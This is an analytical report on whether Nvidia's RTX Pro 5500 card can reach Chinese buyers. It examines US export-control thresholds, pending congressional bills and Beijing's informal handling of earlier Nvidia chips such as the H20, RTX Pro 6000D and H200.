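The card was not yet on general sale outside China in October. 凤凰网 found that Nvidia's product page still described it as "coming soon" and showed no price on 21 October. A lack of deliveries to China would become a sign of trouble if customers in other countries had received their cards by the end of March 2027 and Chinese buyers had not. Even then, it would take more evidence to tell whether Beijing, Washington or Nvidia's choice of customers was responsible.

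## Could US rules stop the RTX Pro 5500 before it ships?

The RTX Pro 5500 probably needs no US licence to go to China if Nvidia has capped its AI speed below the licensing limit, which the hardware could otherwise exceed. Nvidia does not appear to have published the number that would confirm this. Congress could change the law in December 2026, before the first cards are due. BIS could act even sooner by sending Nvidia a letter.

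Early coverage in September left open whether Washington would let the card go to China. By October, Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* described the card as fully compliant with US restrictions. That description may come from Nvidia or its customers, who would know, but neither Nvidia nor BIS seems to have published an export classification.

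### What the control entry requires

Entry 3A090 covers every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips meant for data centres. The 4,800 limit applies to gaming cards too, as PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* explains.

The best guide to the RTX Pro 5500 is the RTX 5090, because the two cards have the same number of working cores. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* lists the RTX 5090 at 3,352 AI TOPS, which is a TPP of 6,704, or 40% over the limit. Nvidia's version for China, the RTX 5090 D, has the same cores and clock speeds but only 2,375 AI TOPS, which lowers its TPP to 4,750.

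The table adds two workstation cards, using the ratings on Nvidia's own product pages for the RTX Pro 6000 and the RTX Pro 5000.

| Card | AI TOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 4,750 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 2,064 | 4,128 |
| RTX Pro 5500 without a cap | about 3,350 | about 6,700 |
| RTX Pro 5500 with a cap | under 2,400 | under 4,800 |

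The entry also depends on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Under the text BIS adopted in October 2023, there are four possible outcomes for this card:

| | Not designed or marketed for data centres | Designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 4,800 | No licence or notice | Licence or advance notice, depending on performance density |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS, which can demand a licence | Licence |

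Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS uses it to stop manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling many small, fast chips. The GB202 processor measures about 750 square millimetres, so a TPP of 4,750 gives a density of 6.3, above the entry's limit of 5.92. A data-centre card with that density would need a licence even though its TPP alone would not require one.

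The word "workstation" in the card's name therefore helps the legal case for the exemption, but TechRadar reports that Nvidia built the card for rack-mounted workstations, and Chinese buyers plan to put eight in each server. BIS could argue that Nvidia is marketing the card for data centres by taking million-card orders from ByteDance. Nvidia could reply that the entry covers how it designs and markets a chip, not how buyers use it.

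The advance-notice route looks less useful than it sounds, because an exporter has to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping and BIS can then refuse. Nvidia built a slower card for China even though the RTX 4090 was only about 10% over the limit, which suggests that it did not want to depend on BIS's answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to these thresholds.

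### Signs that Nvidia designed the card to comply

The RTX Pro 5500's memory bandwidth is the best clue to whether US rules could stop it. Eastgate Software's *Nvidia's scaled-down RTX Pro 6000 may fuel China's AI growth* mentions the limits on memory bandwidth and on the links between chips that Washington added in April 2025. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the bandwidth limit was 1,400GB/s and that the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's workstation card for China, had 1,398GB/s. The RTX Pro 5500 also has 1,398GB/s.

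This is unlikely to be a coincidence. TechRadar counts 28 memory modules on the two sides of the board. Modules in that arrangement normally use 16 data connections each, which makes 448, the number Lilly suspected. At the speed of the RTX 5090's memory, they would carry 1,568GB/s. Nvidia seems to have slowed the memory by 11%, even though a US reseller lists the card at $17,999, and the 1,400GB/s limit is the most likely reason. If Nvidia slowed the memory to meet that limit, it is very unlikely to have left the TPP 40% too high.

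Nvidia's supply plan supports the same conclusion. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for the H200 caps a licensed chip's exports to China at half the number US customers receive. Under that rule, if Nvidia makes three million RTX Pro 5500s in 2027, it could send at most one million to China, and only if the other two million went to US customers. But the plan reported in September was for 500,000 a quarter, or two million a year, so Nvidia presumably doesn't expect the cap to apply.

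If the card needs a licence, it could still qualify for case-by-case review because its TPP and bandwidth are far below the H200's. 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* says the rule effectively excludes models sold only in China, but this card is also for sale in the United States.

There is no sign of a separate China version. Nvidia used to make these by cutting down existing cards, as HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* describes, and usually added a "D" to the name. The RTX Pro 5500 looks more like the RTX 5880, an older workstation card with a TPP of 4,432 that Nvidia sold worldwide, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Launches RTX 5880 ProViz Card*.

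### How BIS could still step in

A card outside 3A090 can still need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Since 2022, BIS has defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations a second) of 32-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of 400 server racks. About 1,800 RTX Pro 5500s would reach that threshold, assuming performance scales with core count from the RTX Pro 6000's rating of 125 trillion operations a second. Weimob's planned cluster of 5,000 could count as a supercomputer if the cards worked as a single system.

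In practice, this rule has been a weak barrier. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that a Tencent cluster of H20 chips probably breached it. BIS does not appear to have taken any public action in response.

A letter would be much more effective, because BIS can tell a company directly that a particular product now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. In April 2025 the government did this with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the published limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The same could happen to the RTX Pro 5500, even if its specifications comply today.

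Going through Hong Kong would not get around such a letter, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Megaspeed and the push in Congress

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of helping China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. On 3 December, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

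Senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. It was the number they most wanted, but he answered evasively and did not give it. Huang said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips were possibly reaching China through smugglers.

Shortly before that hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's consent. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China for at least 18 months.

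The RTX Pro 5500 belongs to the Blackwell generation, but that does not necessarily put it under the ban. Published accounts of the December version describe the chips in general terms and give no technical threshold, so the outcome depends on how the final text defines them:

- A ban on everything in the Blackwell generation would stop the card.
- A ban on chips more powerful than the H200 would not. Even without a cap, the card's TPP would be less than half the H200's 15,832.
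- A ban based on the existing 4,800 limit would stop the card only if Nvidia had not capped it. If Congress also adopted the 1,400GB/s memory limit, the card would pass by 2GB/s.

The first definition seems the least likely because it would ban this card while the much stronger H200 remained eligible for a licence. McGuire describes the Act as codifying restrictions on Blackwell chips, which suggests that Congress mainly wants to stop the president from relaxing the current limits. But lawmakers are acting quickly after a scandal, and a broad definition would be easy to write.

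The Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That power would matter for the RTX Pro 5500 only if the card needed a licence.

Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, could hinder sales of the card in China even if the sales ban did not apply. Faisal reports that the Commerce Department would have to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by locating them or by monitoring inventories. If the department included the RTX Pro 5500, Nvidia might have to add tracking to millions of cards. Chinese regulators, who questioned the H20's security in 2025, could then refuse them.

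### Will the bill become law?

Congress will probably pass the defence bill with the chip measures in it, though neither chamber had voted on the combined text by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions by mid-October. Faisal wrote on 4 December that leaders could release the agreed package that week. McGuire expects all three chip measures to pass by the end of the year.

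Trump does not appear to have said whether he would sign a defence bill containing the Act. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill. But Trump left Blackwell out of the H200 deal he announced in December 2025, so a ban aimed at Nvidia's top chips would mostly turn his policy into law.

He would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop it. He vetoed one in December 2020, for other reasons, and Congress overrode him. A law signed in late December 2026 could take effect just before the first commercial deliveries, which Nvidia expects between January and March.

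### The November rule and demand inside China

BIS's November rule on overseas data centres may already have pushed up orders for the RTX Pro 5500. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The card's first deliveries are expected in the same quarter.

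Renting remains possible in some cases, because BIS will review licence applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies and online shops use. ByteDance could therefore keep using rented chips to recommend TikTok videos, but would need licensed capacity or chips in China for its large language models.

The market reacted before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, so they don't have to replace all of the lost capacity inside China.

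If the RTX Pro 5500 is outside the advanced-chip controls, the rule should not stop foreign data centres from using it to serve Chinese customers either. Those data centres could then compete with buyers in China for the same scarce cards.

### The arguments over tighter limits

BIS's case for restricting Chinese access is that large amounts of computing power can train and run models with military and intelligence uses, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons. A limit on each chip does little about this if a company can buy enough weaker ones. At a TPP of 4,750, one quarter's planned supply of 500,000 RTX Pro 5500s would have as much raw computing power as 150,000 H200s:

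500,000 × 4,750 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150,000

That is more than the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia's licensed sales to China could have included in the quarter to October. The cards' slow connections are a drawback mainly in large training runs. So anyone worried about China's total computing power has good reason to want a limit on the number of cards as well as their speed.

Critics also doubt that Nvidia can police its own sales. McGuire calls the Megaspeed affair a massive compliance failure, whether or not Nvidia knew about it. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has obtained enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. They point out that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of that gap is innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it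 first ships them. Some of the servers also contain no AI chips.

American customers may also complain. TechRadar reports that one of Nvidia's board partners could no longer order the GB202 processors and memory it needed for RTX 5090s. A Chinese bulk buyer pays about 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price for a card with the same processor configuration. If the RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence, the January rule's protections for US customers don't apply to it.

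Nvidia argues that the controls are outdated and hurt American companies. Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50%. This is a serious argument over the long run, because a Chinese developer who learns to work with Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia. It is weaker for 2027 because Huawei already struggles to meet Chinese demand. Most RTX Pro 5500s would therefore probably add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei.

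Nvidia also announced on 30 November that it would require firms renting out AI computing outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This would help against smuggling, but it does not address the objection to legal sales of several million cards.

Nvidia may be dropping some of its opposition in Congress. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang may have decided that Nvidia can tolerate a ban on its most powerful chips. The company has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, and such a ban could still let it sell the RTX Pro 5500 there.

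## Why would Beijing admit this card after turning others away?

Chinese companies had a much worse shortage of computing power in 2026 than in 2025, which is probably the main reason Beijing might now admit the RTX Pro 5500 after refusing a very similar card a year earlier. But the shortage can't be the only reason, because officials would then have let in far more H200s than they did. Officials seem to want Nvidia's chips only where Chinese suppliers fall short, and only in quantities they can track.

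### The H20

The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China. Its computing power is modest, but its fast memory makes it good at inference. Washington effectively banned it in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were sending companies letters discouraging its use. According to *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf Times, the guidance was strongest for government and national-security work and was not an outright ban. In some letters, the authorities asked companies why they bought the H20 instead of a Chinese chip, whether they needed to, and whether they had found any security problems in it.

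The Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the industry ministry coordinated this effort, according to Notebookcheck. The Cyberspace Administration told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. Fudzilla reports that the industry ministry reinforced the warning more privately, while the NDRC sent its own message. The industry ministry, which was behind the September 2026 signal, was helping to keep Nvidia out a year earlier.

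The Financial Times traced the sudden pressure against the H20 to a remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. In a television interview on 15 July 2025, he said Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* points out that the word recalls the Opium Wars, and some Chinese leaders found it insulting. Anger may explain the timing, but officials had been urging companies to avoid the chip since at least September 2024.

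Companies responded by holding off on purchases or cutting orders. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production as China Scrutiny Intensifies* reports that Nvidia then told Amkor, Samsung and Foxconn to pause work on the chip. The instruction to ByteDance and Alibaba concerned new orders, so they could probably keep using the H20s they already had.

Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20, even though Biden administration officials had estimated that running advanced AI models would cost those companies three to six times as much without it.

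### The RTX Pro 6000D

The RTX Pro 6000D is the closest parallel to the new card. Both are Blackwell workstation cards with 84GB of memory and 1,398GB/s of bandwidth, and Chinese companies wanted both mainly for inference.

In mid-September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their existing orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). This was harsher than the H20 order because it covered purchases that companies had already arranged. The companies then asked their server suppliers to stop testing too, according to Chinascope's *Lianhe Zaobao*, which summarizes a report in the Singapore newspaper of that name. The authorities did not publish the order, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman would not confirm it.

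The cancelled orders were fairly small. Nvidia had projected shipments of one to two million cards that year, while several Chinese companies had said they would buy tens of thousands. Five companies buying 50,000 each would have taken only 250,000. Stan reports that Chinese firms showed little interest because they hoped Washington would allow stronger chips. Reuters had reported the weak demand just before news of the order broke, and put the card's price at about 50,000 yuan.

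Beijing therefore gave up little by refusing in 2025, and the refusal is weaker evidence of official attitudes than it seems. A year later, ByteDance alone was considering a million RTX Pro 5500s at 85,000 to 90,000 yuan each, 70 to 80% more per card for the same amount of memory at the same speed. Higher memory prices probably account for some of the increase, but buyers had clearly become much keener.

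In 2025, regulators also argued that Chinese chips matched or beat what Nvidia could sell in China. Engadget reports that they reached this conclusion after asking Huawei, Baidu and other domestic chipmakers to compare their products with Nvidia's. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* reports that regulators also judged Cambricon's and Alibaba's products good enough.

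That argument should be stronger now, because Chinese chips have improved and the new Nvidia card's memory is no bigger or faster than the old one's. If Beijing considered only quality, it would refuse the RTX Pro 5500 too.

### State-funded data centres

In autumn 2025, Chinese authorities told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel plans to buy more. Officials would decide about projects further along case by case.

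Reuters' two sources did not identify the body that issued the order, and it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide. At least one private company had to suspend a data centre project that was going to use Nvidia chips in a north-western province.

The order went well beyond an August 2025 rule that, according to CRN Asia, required publicly owned data centres to buy at least half their chips from Chinese producers. It could also limit where companies use the RTX Pro 5500. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a company could be allowed to buy the card but not to install it in a new building that a local government helped finance. There seem to be no reports that Beijing has withdrawn the order.

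### The RTX 5090D V2

Nvidia made the RTX 5090D V2, a slower version of its top gaming card, for China in August 2025. Chinese customs put it on a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report based on a document and two people. Tom's Hardware summarises that evidence in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The document makes the evidence better than usual for this subject.

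The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes the block as an end to import permits and reports that customs had published no formal notice or reason. AI companies had been buying the card as a substitute for the data-centre chips they couldn't get.

Three weeks later, Colorful, a large manufacturer of the cards, told the website Wccftech that there had been no such decision and that it was still making and selling the RTX 5090D V2 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Both accounts could be true if Colorful was using processors that were already in China. Colorful also had an interest in reassuring its customers. No report describes officials cancelling existing orders, and cards already in the country apparently stayed on sale.

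### Four explanations

Each explanation for the change in Beijing's attitude has to fit the H200 as well as the new card.

| Explanation | What it predicts for the H200 | What it predicts for the RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lack computing power for inference | Large imports, since the H200 is also better at inference | Approval in large numbers |
| Beijing wants to protect Huawei and Cambricon in training chips | Tight limits, above all on chips for training | Approval, perhaps only for inference |
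| Beijing is bargaining with Trump | Permission or refusal around the leaders' meetings | Approval as a concession at a meeting |
| Beijing wants to count and ration purchases | Quotas and separate permission for each purchase | A survey of demand, then quotas |

### The shortage

Black-market prices suggest that the shortage was real before the September signal. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that banned Blackwell hardware was selling on China's black market in June 2026 for up to $1.1 million, about twice its original cost. By November, a server rack with Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The two prices may be for different amounts of hardware, so they don't show how fast prices rose.

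Renting chips abroad was also becoming harder. Downing reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a quota requiring 51% of their business to be non-Chinese. That news came too late to explain the ministry's September signal, but it would give officials another reason to follow through.

The best test is whether Chinese chips could have met the demand. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the obvious alternative to the RTX Pro 5500 because Huawei designed it mainly for inference. The table uses the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025 and the prices Reuters reported in March 2026.

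| | RTX Pro 5500 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84GB | 128GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398GB/s | 1,600GB/s |
| TPP | probably under 4,800 | about 8,000 |
| Reported price | 85,000–90,000 yuan | about 50,000 yuan; about 70,000 with faster memory |

On paper, the Huawei chip is better and cheaper. Running a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, it could generate up to 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 20 on the Nvidia card. It would also have 58GB of memory left for other conversations, compared with 14GB. But the cheaper version may not reach the announced memory speed, so these figures could overstate its performance.

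ByteDance still has two reasons to order the Nvidia card. One is that developers know Nvidia's tools and have been reluctant to move their programs to Chinese chips, according to Free Malaysia Today. The other is supply. Huawei reportedly planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, fewer than the number of RTX Pro 5500s that ByteDance alone was considering.

Chinese chipmakers can report good financial results even during a shortage. *Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reports strong growth in revenue and profit at Hygon and Cambricon. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that third-quarter revenue at the memory maker CXMT was about seven times its level a year earlier. But CXMT's chief executive attributed part of its latest growth to higher prices during a memory shortage. Revenue can therefore rise much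 faster than the number of chips customers receive.

The H200 is the big problem for this explanation. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November while Beijing had let only about 10,000 per company into the mainland. At a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX Pro 5500, those stored chips had as much computing power as two million of the cards:

600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 2,000,000 × 4,750

The plan reported in September would supply China with two million cards a year. If officials had cared only about the shortage, they could have got that much computing power almost immediately by admitting the H200s.

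### Protecting Huawei and Cambricon

If Beijing wants to reserve the training market for Chinese companies, that would explain why it restricts the H200 but might welcome a card with slow connections. Chinese developers also depend on Nvidia most for training, so training is a natural place for the government to push them towards Huawei.

But Beijing's earlier decisions don't fit the explanation that it admits chips for inference and saves the training market for Huawei. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and refused the RTX Pro 6000D, although companies wanted both mainly for inference. Its test of need for H200 buyers also favoured companies that wanted to train models, which is the opposite of the condition it would have set to protect Huawei's training market.

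A broader kind of protection fits Beijing's decisions better. Beijing may want Chinese chipmakers to get every sale they can supply, in training or inference, and allow foreign chips only to fill the gap. In 2025 officials believed domestic products could replace the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, so they told companies to use the domestic ones. By September 2026 Huawei could not keep up with Chinese demand, so officials had less reason to keep Nvidia's cards out. H200s for training could come in too, but only in small batches, so that companies still had a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips.

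This also matches the market's direction. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers would probably take a much larger share of the country's AI servers. If Beijing expects its own companies to win, it can be more relaxed about a temporary gap.

How much the card competes with Huawei's chips depends on how many reach China. Two million RTX Pro 5500s a year would be serious competition, with about 1.6 times the total computing power of the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to ship in 2026. But the 60,000 or so that Bloomberg's sources expected in the first few months would have less than 5% of the Ascends' computing power. Nvidia's limited production may therefore protect Huawei without any Chinese quota, although it is unclear whether officials knew in September how few cards Nvidia would have.

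### Bargaining with Trump

The restriction on the RTX 5090D V2 is the best evidence that Beijing uses Nvidia's chips to send messages to Washington. Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, with Huang in his delegation, and customs began blocking the card on the day they left. Tom's Hardware suggests that Beijing may have wanted to show the US that China did not need downgraded chips.

The order against the RTX Pro 6000D also came days after Chinese officials announced that Nvidia broke antitrust law after its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) notes that China has used antitrust investigations to express displeasure with US trade policy. Some analysts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao thought Beijing was simply trying to get better terms in trade talks. Huang said the two countries had "larger agendas to work out".

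If Beijing was refusing weak chips to get stronger ones, the tactic seemed to work, because Trump offered the H200 less than three months later. But Chinese customs barred the H200 in January. Perhaps officials were holding out for the newest Blackwell chips, though a negotiator who wanted more computing power would normally take the H200 and keep asking for better chips.

The US account of the May summit does not support this explanation either. Asia Times reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls" at the meeting and that the decision on H200 imports was Beijing's. He might have wanted to play down a failed negotiation. Even so, Beijing granted its larger H200 permissions in the summer, between the May meeting and the next one in September, and there is no report that it allowed more imports after the leaders met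 again in November.

Diplomacy may have affected when the ministry spoke to companies, but it probably didn't decide whether they could have the card. The September signal came in the same month as a Trump–Xi meeting, so it could have been a concession, but neither government announced it. Private messages to ByteDance and other companies would be an odd concession to Trump, who likes to announce deals himself.

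### Counting and rationing

Beijing's wish to count purchases best explains why it blocked one Blackwell card in May and encouraged another in September. The black-market prices suggest that computing power was already short by June, so the shortage doesn't explain the difference. Performance doesn't explain it either, because both cards use the same processor family and AI companies were buying both for similar work.

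Companies buy the two cards in different ways. Nvidia sold the RTX 5090D V2 to gamers and animators, so an AI company could buy it through ordinary dealers without telling officials what it was for. The large orders for the RTX Pro 5500 come from a few well-known companies, which can tell the industry ministry how many they want and why. If Beijing approves those purchases, it will know roughly where most of the cards are going, whereas it has much less idea where smuggled chips go.

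Rationing also fits the H200, since Beijing planned a limited total in July and then approved purchases one at a time.

However, this explanation mostly covers how Beijing manages imports, and doesn't explain why officials would allow 10,000 chips rather than 100,000, or none at all. In August 2025 they asked companies about the H20 while discouraging them from buying it, so officials can survey demand and still refuse a chip. The size of the ration more likely depends on the shortage and the wish to protect Chinese chipmakers.

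National pride could also make it easier for Beijing to approve a chip that wasn't made just for China. Nvidia made the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2 for China, but it designed the H200 for customers everywhere and is offering the RTX Pro 5500 in the United States too. Lutnick boasted in the same interview that China was getting America's "fourth best" chip. After the May restriction, a columnist quoted by Asia Times concluded that China no longer wanted even downgraded foreign chips.

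I think pride was a minor influence, because Beijing also resisted the H200 for months and Nvidia appears to have slowed the new card's memory to meet a US limit.

### How Beijing controls purchases

Beijing's usual method has four parts, and officials can use them in almost any order:

- **Unpublished guidance.** Officials call companies in, send letters or speak to them privately. The companies know that ignoring the advice could cause them trouble elsewhere, so it works without a law.
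- **Surveys of demand.** Companies state how many chips they want, what for, and why a Chinese product would not be enough.
- **Case-by-case permission.** The NDRC decided on H200 purchases one at a time, and the order on state-funded data centres left the more advanced projects to individual decisions.
- **Easy reversal.** With no published rule to repeal, officials can change their instructions in a day and need not admit that the policy has changed.

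Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policies, lists Beijing's measures against the H20, the RTX Pro 6000D, foreign chips in state-funded data centres, the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2. Every entry includes the word "reportedly", which shows that even specialists who track such measures have to rely on news reports.

This method lets the government test a restriction on a few large companies before extending it, or make an exception for one buyer without offering the same terms to everyone. The government can also respond quickly when Chinese chipmakers fall behind or catch up.

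Shifting permissions mainly hurt buyers and suppliers. A company that doesn't know whether today's permission will last has good reason to order more chips than it needs while it can. Officials can also reverse an instruction much faster than Nvidia can restart a production line, so a refusal can keep reducing supply after Beijing lifts it. Nvidia paused H20 production after the 2025 guidance and had to restart H200 production in March 2026.

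The secrecy also causes confusion. When Colorful and the Financial Times disagreed about the RTX 5090D V2, no public notice could settle the matter. A dealer might learn the answer only when customs released or held the next shipment.

### Strategy or disagreement?

The analysts in Lianhe Zaobao who saw the RTX Pro 6000D order as trade bargaining assumed that Beijing was acting as a single negotiator. The messages about the H20 support that view, because three agencies used different channels to push companies in the same direction, which would be difficult without some agreement between them.

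Other accounts suggest real disagreement. TechCentral.ie reports that other ministries still welcomed Huang during his visit in July 2025, the same month the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over security. A source close to the regulators told the Financial Times that Lutnick's remark gave "the coalition" another reason to push for Chinese chips. The word "coalition" suggests a group within the government that shared this aim, and others may not have belonged to it. TrendForce reports that the pressure within Beijing to block the H200 in May 2026 came amid fears that large imports would weaken the domestic industry.

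The agencies also have different jobs. The industry ministry has to consider both Chinese chipmakers and the internet companies that need computing power. The Cyberspace Administration is responsible for security and would get much of the blame if an American chip turned out to contain a tracking device. The two could disagree about a particular shipment even if they agreed that China should eventually stop depending on Nvidia.

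In January 2026, two ministries conditionally approved H200 purchases about two weeks after customs had told agents that the chip could not enter China. Disagreement among officials seems to me a better explanation than a deliberate strategy. Beijing could have sent mixed signals on purpose, for instance to keep Washington guessing, but that would also have left Chinese companies unable to plan. Officials have fairly consistently favoured Chinese chips over the longer period, so they probably disagree about how fast to replace Nvidia.
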